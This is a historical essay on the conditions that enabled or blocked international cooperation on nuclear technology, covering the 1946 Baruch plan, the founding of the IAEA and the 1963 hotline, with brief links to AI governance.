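# Historical conditions that made international cooperation on dangerous technologies possible

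## Nuclear technology, its early diplomacy and the claim about three conditions

International cooperation on a dangerous technology means that states agree to share it, to limit it, or to lower the chance that it causes a disaster. Nuclear energy is the case with the richest record. In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb exploded, scientists began to press for "international control", the term then used for placing atomic energy under an international authority. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on such an authority in 1946. Ten years later both accepted a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which aims to stop more states from getting the bomb, followed in 1968. People who work on rules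 for artificial intelligence have recently returned to this record to learn what made agreement possible and what so often prevented it.

### Why reactors and bombs share a fuel

A reactor and a bomb run on the same reaction. A neutron splits an atom of uranium-235, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. According to *Nuclear 101*, a primer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a reactor releases the energy slowly to make electricity, while a bomb releases it all at once.

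Natural uranium must be enriched, meaning its share of uranium-235 must be raised, before it can be used in a bomb. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment is difficult and expensive because the two are isotopes, forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons, and they behave almost identically in chemical processes. An ordinary power reactor needs uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Uranium at 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon makers typically want about 90 per cent.

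Reactor fuel is much closer to bomb material than it looks from those figures. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To raise that share to 4 per cent, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms. It must remove about 965 to reach 20 per cent and about 992 to reach 90 per cent. These counts assume that the plant loses no uranium-235, and the effort required does not follow them exactly, but most of the work comes at the start. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, estimates that a state with 20 per cent material has already made about 90 per cent of the effort needed to produce weapons-grade material.

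Plutonium offers another route. Reactors make it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. Separation is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that workers need heavy shielding and remote handling. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reports that the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity" for accounting purposes. In arms control, "fissile material" usually means these two substances.

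Experts disagree about how much of a proliferation threat ordinary power reactors pose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation does not regard them as a major threat, since only about 1 per cent of their used fuel is fissile plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that plutonium of every grade can make a weapon. On either view, the danger depends on whether the state has a reprocessing plant. The Office of Technology Assessment found that even a pilot-scale reprocessing plant can yield enough plutonium for weapons, and that many commercial enrichment plants could make enough highly enriched uranium for hundreds of weapons a year if their owners reconfigured them.

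Nuclear energy is therefore a dual-use technology, serving both civilian and military ends. The basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades. The hard part of building a bomb is getting the material, and the plants that make it also have a peaceful purpose. An inspector who sees an enrichment plant learns what its owner could do but very little about what the owner intends. A country can also have nuclear electricity without such a plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018) points out that states can buy fuel on an international market with spare capacity, and that buying is cheaper for small programmes.

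American officials understood the problem from the beginning. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive text), a plan written for the State Department in 1946, called peaceful and military development "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. It argued that if each country kept its own plants and merely promised not to build bombs, its neighbours could rely only on its good faith. Banning the technology had little appeal either, because it would mean giving up the electricity and medical uses.

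### Chronology, 1944 to 1970

Dates up to 1946 come from Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019) gives the day of the first Soviet test, KEYT's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* gives the date when a reactor first produced electricity, and the IAEA's *Statute* page gives the agency's founding dates.

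| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1944 | Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, urges President Roosevelt to seek international control |
| September 1944 | Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warn that other countries could catch up within four years |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
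| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada declare for international control |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to a United Nations commission |
| 31 December 1946 | Ten members vote for the plan; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain, in effect a veto |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| December 1951 | A reactor in Idaho generates the first nuclear electricity |
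| November 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb |
| March 1953 | Stalin dies |
| 8 December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an international atomic energy agency |
| 23 October 1956 | Eighty-one states approve the IAEA's Statute |
| 29 July 1957 | The Statute comes into force |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 20 June 1963 | Washington and Moscow agree on a direct communications link, the "hotline" |
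| 5 August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| 5 March 1970 | The NPT comes into force |

The Soviet hydrogen bomb is harder to date. Zaidi and Dafoe put it in November 1955, but Eisenhower told the General Assembly in December 1953 that the Soviet Union had already exploded at least one device involving thermonuclear reactions. Both can be right, because the 1953 device got part of its yield from fusion and the 1955 test was the first Soviet test of a full two-stage design.

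### The claim, and how one would test it

One explanation for the cooperation that followed Eisenhower's speech rests on three conditions. The world had seen at Hiroshima and Nagasaki what the bomb could do. The United States had lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons and could no longer expect to overcome the Soviet Union by force. People were still recovering from the Second World War and wanted peace.

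Each of these is an enabling condition, meaning a circumstance that made agreement possible or more likely. The term covers claims of very different strength, which can be wrong in different ways.

A condition is necessary if states never agree without it, so a single agreement made without it shows that it isn't necessary. Recovery from the war, taken literally, was not necessary for nuclear agreements in general, because the NPT opened for signature twenty-three years after the war ended. It might still have been necessary for the IAEA.

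A condition is sufficient only if agreement always follows from it, so a single case where the condition held and agreement failed shows that it is not sufficient. In 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and the end of the war, officials took a radical plan seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the growing perception of the atomic threat and the recent experience of "an awful war". The plan still failed, so fear and the wish for peace were not sufficient, even together.

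Adding the loss of the American monopoly as a condition means that 1946 is no longer a counterexample to the claim, since the United States still had its monopoly then. The years from August 1949 to December 1953 are a harder test. The Soviet Union had the bomb, everyone remembered Hiroshima, and Europe was still rebuilding, yet a race for the hydrogen bomb followed. A defender of the claim could reply that the wish for peace had weakened by then. Some evidence supports this. War broke out in Korea in 1950, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that American public support for a preventive war on the Soviet Union began to grow appreciably only after that year. But the reply works only if the wish for peace can be measured separately, for example from polls or votes, because inferring it from the fact that states agreed would make the explanation circular.

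Most conditions probably make agreement more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. No single case can refute the claim that a condition has this effect. Testing the claim requires either many cases, to see whether agreement is more common where the condition holds, or internal memoranda, minutes and letters in which officials give the condition as a reason for their decision or change their minds when it changes.

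### Why 1946 and 1953 to 1957 cannot settle it

The obvious move is to set the failure beside the success and look for what changed.

| | 1946 | 1953 to 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities already destroyed by the bomb | Yes | Yes |
| American monopoly | Intact | Gone since 1949 |
| Hydrogen bomb | None | American test in 1952, Soviet tests in 1953 and 1955 |
| Soviet leadership | Stalin | Stalin's successors |
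| Nuclear electricity | A hope | A fact since 1951 |
| Time since the war | About a year | Eight to twelve years |
| American proposal | An authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work, with punishments no veto could stop | An agency to hold donated nuclear material and supply it for peaceful uses |

The memory of Hiroshima is the same in both columns, so it cannot by itself account for the difference. The comparison shows very little else. Six rows differ, and any one of them or any combination could be the cause, which gives 63 possible explanations (2⁶ − 1) that fit the outcome equally well. Isolating the monopoly as the cause would require a case identical to 1946 except that the Soviet Union already had a bomb.

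The last row fits the claim about three conditions least well. The American plan of 1946 would eventually have taken away every country's bombs, whereas in 1953 Eisenhower asked for contributions of nuclear material that he expected to be small at first. He told the General Assembly that his proposal could go ahead without the suspicions raised by any attempt at complete worldwide inspection. States may well have agreed in 1956 simply because less was asked of them, in which case conditions in the wider world did not need to improve.

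These two cases are also not really separate, because the same governments took part in both and the people who drafted the later proposal knew how the earlier one had ended. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies such as AI, warn that even that period is to some extent a single observation ("n=1"), because one large shock to the decision-making could have produced a different result. They advise studying how officials took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies at the many moments within the episode, rather than treating the outcome as the main evidence.

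Zaidi and Dafoe also judge that the failure of 1946 was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. This is in slight tension with the warning about shocks, though the hypothetical shocks they have in mind are large, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 or the two powers being equal in both nuclear and conventional arms. Overdetermination makes it hard to test any one condition, because if several obstacles were each enough to stop the plan, its failure is no evidence that removing the American monopoly would have saved it. Their account of the Soviet side is also thinner, since they had far less historical work to draw on there than for the United States.

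A negotiator's view of the talks doesn't make their success look any more inevitable. According to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*, Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute, thought the most significant thing about the talks was that they succeeded.

### Sharing, restricting and reducing risk

"Cooperation" on nuclear technology has meant at least three different things, and a condition that helps with one may do nothing for another.

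Sharing a technology means giving other states access to it, for example by supplying reactors, fuel or training. A supplier can do this with any willing recipient, without its main rival's consent. Restricting a technology means that states give up activities such as building bombs or testing them in the atmosphere. Each party then has to worry about whether the others are cheating, so restriction usually needs verification, a way to check that parties are keeping the agreement. States can reduce the risk of accidents or war without removing any weapons.

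The 1963 hotline is a clear example of risk reduction, since neither side gave up a warhead or handed over any nuclear technology. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, presented it as a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". PNND, a network of parliamentarians for disarmament, traces drafts of the idea back to 1954 and says the Cuban missile crisis finally prompted the agreement. Fear seems to have mattered a good deal, and it came from a recent near miss, seventeen years after Hiroshima.

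Other arrangements mix the kinds, as the plan of 1946 did by combining restriction with sharing. From the start, the IAEA has had to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose (the Statute, quoted in the IAEA's *History*). The second duty covers only assistance that passes through the agency or comes under its supervision, so it did not apply to the bombs that the United States and the Soviet Union were building for themselves. By the count that Zaidi and Dafoe use, the number of nuclear weapons rose from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and states approved the IAEA in the middle of that increase.

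## Shared fear of destruction and the failed plan of 1946

Fear of the bomb came before the other conditions, and for some months in 1945 and 1946 it looked strong enough to produce an agreement by itself. Governments normally refuse to let foreigners own mines or run factories on their territory, because they can live with the status quo. A weapon that destroys a city makes the status quo seem much worse, so a government may consider terms it would otherwise have dismissed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the 1940s that a spectacularly disruptive technology widens the range of policies that politicians will take seriously, and that a sense of international crisis widens it further.

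But fear also makes it more dangerous to trust a rival. Suppose a government loses R if there is no agreement and an arms race follows, C if it keeps an agreement while its rival cheats, and nothing if both sides comply. If it thinks the rival will cheat with probability p, its expected loss from signing is pC, so it should sign only if p is below R/C. If R is 40 and C is 80, it will sign as long as it puts the chance of cheating below 50 per cent. If the bomb doubles both losses, the government is much more frightened, but the threshold is still 50 per cent. Fear favours agreement only if it makes the arms race look worse by a larger factor than it does betrayal.

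This explanation leaves out much, including the hope of winning the arms race, but it does show why frightened people could agree in 1946 that something radical was necessary and still refuse every offer.

### From Bohr to the Acheson committee

Very few people could fear the bomb in 1944, because it was secret and unfinished. Niels Bohr took his worries to Churchill in May and to Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of a post-war arms race that only international control could prevent. He wanted a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security", but did not specify how to check compliance, what to do with existing plants, or in what order states would act. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he mainly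 came across as a possible security risk.

In a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 30 September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant proposed sharing the science behind the atomic bomb with all countries, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and sending inspectors from an international organisation. They expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and thought that only international agreements could give security against the bigger bombs that would follow. Their fear depended on this forecast, and anyone who believed General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had much less reason to share it. By the end of 1945, Groves was usually predicting that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away.

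After Hiroshima, fear of atomic destruction became widespread, and officials proposed bolder plans. In November 1945 Bush proposed a plan in stages, ending with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, adopted a modified version in December. He had been more hawkish, but changed his mind partly because the bomb had not helped him in negotiations with the Soviets. At a conference in Moscow that month, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

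Besides fear, Zaidi and Dafoe credit the recent war, the general enthusiasm for new international institutions, and the campaigning of atomic scientists. But the war and the new institutions affected every kind of weapon, and they found that no other armament attracted comparable proposals in the 1940s. The nearest parallel they know of is the control of aviation, for which people had been proposing schemes since 1920. The lack of comparable proposals for other weapons is decent evidence that fear of the bomb in particular made radical plans respectable.

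### How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have worked

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what safeguards the United States should ask for. Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee handed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. In about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

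Like most people who had looked at the problem, they first considered relying on inspectors. They soon agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not give security as long as governments ran plants that could make bomb material. They cited an estimate that one diffusion-type enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and worried that able scientists would not want such dreary work. Their main objection was to national rivalry, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

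Their alternative was based on the fact that uranium was the only material found in nature in any quantity that could sustain a chain reaction. An organisation that controlled the world's uranium could therefore control everything made from it.

The consultants then divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. They counted an activity as dangerous if it helped solve any of the main problems of making a bomb, which were getting the ore, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning these into a weapon. Mining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors and research on atomic explosives were therefore dangerous. They counted medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers as safe, along with small research reactors and, with some hesitation, power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs.

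A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own and run all the dangerous activities in every country. It would eventually take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Governments and companies could carry on the safe activities under licence, using fuel leased from the Authority. But the safe reactors needed fuel made in dangerous reactors, which would generate roughly one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe ones, so the Authority would still produce about half of the world's atomic power.

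The plan's best idea was to make violations easier to detect. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be a violation. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light", meaning that nobody would have to wait for proof that the ore was going into bombs. The same applied to an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor outside the Authority's control. Inspectors would only have to establish whether a large industrial site existed. If countries had been allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have had to work out what each mine's owner intended to do with the ore, which they can rarely do.

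The consultants proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have similar facilities on theirs. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against a host country. Security would come mostly from warning time. A country that took the fuel out of a single denatured power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

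One weakness of the report was that denaturing does not work as well as the consultants hoped. Critics pointed this out within weeks, including Groves, who had signed the covering letter recommending the report. The consultants also said little about what other countries would do once there was warning of a violation, beyond taking "appropriate action". And they left the timetable to future negotiation. They thought the order of steps might determine whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

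### Baruch and Gromyko

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. He kept most of its structure but changed the parts that mattered most to the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch announced his plan to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech that began by offering a choice between "the quick and the dead". Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005), a retrospective named after that line, describes the plan as revolutionary and as a failure. Baruch appealed to fear throughout the speech but did not rely on it. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb", because the terror of earlier weapons had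 never stopped people from using them.

So Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment for anyone who had a bomb or bomb material illegally, seized the Authority's property, obstructed its work or ran a dangerous project without its licence. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. Baruch justified this by the shortage of time, since a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

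He also set the timetable on American terms. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system, including the penalties, was in effective operation. He explained that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon. He proposed leaving more of the mining and refining to private industry, under inspection or licence.

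Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Zaidi and Dafoe summarise both proposals, and the main differences are these:

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A survey of uranium and other resources, including Soviet ones | A treaty banning the production and use of atomic bombs |
| American bombs | Given up once control is working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty's coming into force |
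| Dangerous plants | Under an international authority | Left to national governments |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Removed for atomic violations | Kept for all atomic matters |
| Exposed if the process stops halfway | The Soviet Union | The United States |

### Who goes first

The last row of the table describes a commitment problem, in which one side must act first and cannot make the other side keep its promise afterwards.

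Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have shown outsiders its uranium deposits and atomic facilities while the United States went on making bombs. The United States could then have stopped the process and lost almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. They also point out that the information could have helped the United States plan a preventive attack, which some American generals and writers did call for in the following years. Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce, saw the problem. He thought the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium reserves, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue.

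Gromyko's plan would have left the United States just as exposed. The Americans were bringing their army home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet forces in Europe. They would have had to destroy their bombs within three months and then trust the Soviet Union to comply. Each government would have punished its own violations, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any international action.

Negotiators often get round such problems by dividing an exchange into small matching steps. That was difficult here because the two sides had different things to give up. The Soviet Union had no bombs to dismantle one by one, and once it had revealed the location of a mine or a reactor, it could not make the information secret again. The United States would have revealed a secret just by giving an honest count of its bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, one military plan of January 1946 assumed that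 the air force had 196 atomic bombs when the whole country had about seven.

Barnard and colleagues had been frank about the imbalance. If the plan broke down during the transition, they wrote, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They meant to reassure Americans, but the Government Printing Office sold the report to the public for 20 cents, so Soviet officials could read it too.

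The veto took up much more of the argument than it deserved. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop other countries from going to war. But Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to drop the demand.

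### The vote of December 1946

In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) found that the differences between the two sides' opening proposals changed little during the negotiations that followed. A scientific and technical committee reported in October on whether control was feasible. That month Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in New York making conciliatory remarks, and American officials expected him to be fairly mild. He then attacked the plan, and Baruch personally, before the General Assembly.

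Fear had probably begun to fade by mid-1946. On 21 June, a week after Baruch's speech, an editorial writer in The Spectator (1946) asked for "a truce to great speeches" and for close factual study. The writer described "the first shock of horror" as already past and treated keeping the public's attention on the question as a task in itself. One British editorial is limited evidence, but it fits events in Washington, where officials had given up hope of agreement by the middle of the year and, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, were negotiating only for propaganda.

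On 30 December, the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (The date often given, 31 December, is the date of its report to the Security Council.) The New York Herald Tribune's report, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called the result a "historic agreement" but also recorded Gromyko's objection that removing the veto would violate the United Nations Charter. His objection mattered more than the ten votes because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them.

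The talks continued for almost three more years. The Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947, and in May 1948 the commission acknowledged a stalemate in its third report. The members suspended their discussions in November 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

### Why it failed

The simplest explanation for the plan's failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would not have given it up under any agreement. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building one. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, and Zaidi and Dafoe find little sign that he feared either the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race. He thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned the project. The introduction to the Soviet documents in the University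 of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* similarly suggests that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

The plan may instead have failed because of the American terms. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to expose itself early in return for an American promise to disarm at an unspecified date, while the United States and its friends held most of the votes in the United Nations. Even a Soviet government that did not want to build a bomb might have refused. Many American officials also had little desire for the plan to succeed, because they saw the bomb as diplomatic leverage and were confident of staying ahead in any arms race. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that if atomic weapons were to exist, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most".

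General mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union made agreement harder. In February and March 1946, a Soviet spy ring became public, the diplomat George Kennan sent Washington his "Long Telegram" against cooperation with Moscow, and Soviet troops missed a deadline for leaving Iran. American support for international control dropped sharply after the spy scandal. But mistrust can't be the whole explanation for the plan's failure, because it was also the reason to have a system of control instead of relying on promises.

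Domestic politics also mattered, mostly by weakening the American offer. Byrnes had left powerful sceptics in Congress out of his diplomacy in late 1945, and they turned against it. Truman then picked Baruch partly to please them. The scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of 1946 fighting over who would control atomic energy inside the United States. But better management in Washington probably would not have changed Stalin's mind.

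Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined because of these causes. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have prevented it, and think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or leaders who worried far more about where an arms race would lead. They also see an underlying problem that no wording of the plan could have solved, because any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival.

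Nobody ever made Stalin a balanced offer, so nobody knows for certain that he would have refused one. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left the timetable open, and the plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 allowed countries to begin one stage before finishing the previous one. Baruch then fixed the order of the stages to suit the United States. Wu lists excessive American reliance on a technical plan and inattention to Soviet requirements among the distinctive features of the talks. In the same recollection, Gromyko also said that Stalin understood perfectly well that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If that belief influenced Stalin's position, a credible American offer in the autumn of 1945, before the spy scandal and the Long Telegram, might have had some chance.

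This argument is convincing about the American offer but much less convincing about what a fairer offer would have achieved. Stalin had decided to build the bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms can't have caused that decision. His refusal to admit foreign inspectors would have defeated any version of the plan that began with a survey of the world's uranium, and without control of uranium the plan could not give reliable warning that a country was building a bomb. A fairer timetable might have led to a longer negotiation or a modest agreement to exchange scientific information, but probably not to an Atomic Development Authority.

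The failure is also weaker evidence than it first appears that shared fear does not help cooperation. The public and the scientists were afraid, but Stalin and many American decision-makers expected to do well enough in an arms race. In the terms used earlier, they thought that R was small and C was large. Groves's twenty-year estimate and Stalin's investment in his own bomb are evidence of this, independent of how the talks ended.

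### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

Sixteen years later, the Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaderships at the same time. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade while his advisers prepared for air strikes and an invasion. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American aircraft over the island and killed its pilot. The next day Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

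During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev could communicate only slowly. The American embassy in Moscow received Khrushchev's letter of 26 October in the morning, Washington time, but the State Department did not begin to receive the text until that evening. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was announcing decisions over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels took too long.

In an agreement signed on 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in an emergency. It was a teleprinter line rather than a telephone. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup. The link was working by the end of August.

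The Cuban missile crisis led to an agreement when the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had not, partly because Hiroshima had frightened the American and Soviet governments in different ways. Many Americans saw it as a warning about future wars. Stalin saw that his main rival had a weapon he lacked, and he sped up his own programme. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both faced the same war, and either could have started it through his own mistake or a subordinate's.

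The crisis also pointed to a more specific remedy than Hiroshima had. People who had spent the last week of October waiting for telegrams could conclude that they needed a faster line of communication. Reading about Hiroshima could lead people to want a new kind of international authority, an end to war, or a larger arsenal.

Most important, neither side had to worry about going first with the hotline. If the Soviet Union had ignored its teleprinter, the United States would have lost only the cost of the equipment. In the earlier notation, R/C was close to one, so a government could sign even if it expected its rival to behave badly. The link also required no inspectors, revealed no military secrets, and did not need a treaty ratified by the Senate.

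The idea of a direct line between the two governments was already circulating by about 1960, but they did not agree to set one up until after the Cuban missile crisis, when they did so within eight months. This suggests that fear mattered even though the agreement required little of either side. It is better evidence for the effect of fear than a comparison between 1946 and the 1950s, because the proposal itself had changed much less. Other conditions had changed, however. Both countries now had long-range missiles that could arrive in about half an hour, which made a fast line more useful with or without the crisis.

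The agreement was narrow because the two leaders shared only the fear of a war that neither had chosen. They still feared each other's weapons, and any agreement to reduce them would have brought back the questions of who would act first and who could inspect. Even the treaty that banned most nuclear tests that August left out underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspection.

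Fear also worked against cooperation. John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, negotiated the details of the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba with Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister. Kuznetsov reportedly warned him that the Soviet Union would never let itself be caught in such a position again. Over the following years it built long-range missiles until it had as many as the United States.

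## The loss of the American monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks, from the test in New Mexico in July 1945 to the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. The United States was also losing its long lead in civilian nuclear technology, to its allies as well as to the Soviet Union. People who credit the end of the monopoly with making later agreements possible usually have the Soviet bomb in mind, but both losses gave the United States reasons to cooperate. It had reason to want restraint from the Soviet Union once both countries had the bomb, and reason to stop withholding civilian technology from other countries once they were developing their own reactors.

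### Secrecy by law

While Baruch and Gromyko argued in New York, Congress was making it a crime for Americans to help other countries with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that made it. Nobody could export fissile material or take part in producing it abroad. Data on making weapons, producing fissile material and using that material to generate power became "restricted data", which was secret unless the Commission decided that it could safely publish it. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

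Congress barred any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy, even with countries that wanted only electricity, until it had declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards against destructive uses were in place. After the vote of December 1946, that meant waiting indefinitely. The United States did share some harmless materials, such as the radioisotopes it sent to friendly countries in the late 1940s for research and medicine, according to Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*.

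The refusal hit Britain especially hard, because British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project and expected the partnership to continue. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it might well have wanted anyway, and it tested one in October 1952 despite American secrecy. Congress made a small concession in October 1951 with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed certain restricted data to go to other nations, subject to restrictions and a decision by the President.

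### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

Secrecy made sense if it delayed the Soviet Union for long enough, and American intelligence analysts thought it would. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces their forecasts:

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
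| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb five days after the last in a series of American forecasts of when it would do so. That forecast's "most probable" date was nearly four years too late, though its earliest date was off by less than a year. Steury points out that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time.

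Analysts misjudged how soon the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb mainly because they underestimated its uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich foreign ores and restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, whereas the United States had access to ore with 50 per cent or more. Analysts estimated Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and did not know about deposits that the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals.

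The analysts had evidence that these estimates were wrong. In January 1947 they learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal from ore, and each month's shipment could produce up to 60 tons of uranium. But the analysts decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a project of that size, and they kept their forecast.

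A monopolist is especially likely to make this mistake. American officials had worked hard to deny the Soviet Union uranium and equipment, so they tended to assume that it lacked both. Carl Robichaud concludes in the magazine Asterisk that Stalin's success showed the technical obstacles to be weaker than people had thought. The test therefore changed American beliefs about other countries too, since a government that had underestimated the Soviet Union had less reason to be confident that secrecy would hold back anyone else.

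### What the Soviet bomb changed

A Soviet promise not to use atomic bombs was worth very little to the United States while the Soviet Union had none. After 1949 it was worth a good deal, and having more bombs than the Soviet Union was a poor substitute. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that the Soviet Union might have up to 50 bombs by 1955 if it completed its first in 1950. According to Krige, the United States had 841 in 1952. But if the Soviet Union launched 50 bombs and American defences stopped nine out of ten, five would still reach their targets. More American bombs would not prevent this, and the United States could only threaten to retaliate.

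Hydrogen weapons greatly increased the destructive power available to both countries. The Soviet device tested in August 1953 released roughly 400 kilotons, more than twenty times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The American "Bravo" test of March 1954 reached 15 megatons, over a thousand times as much as Hiroshima.

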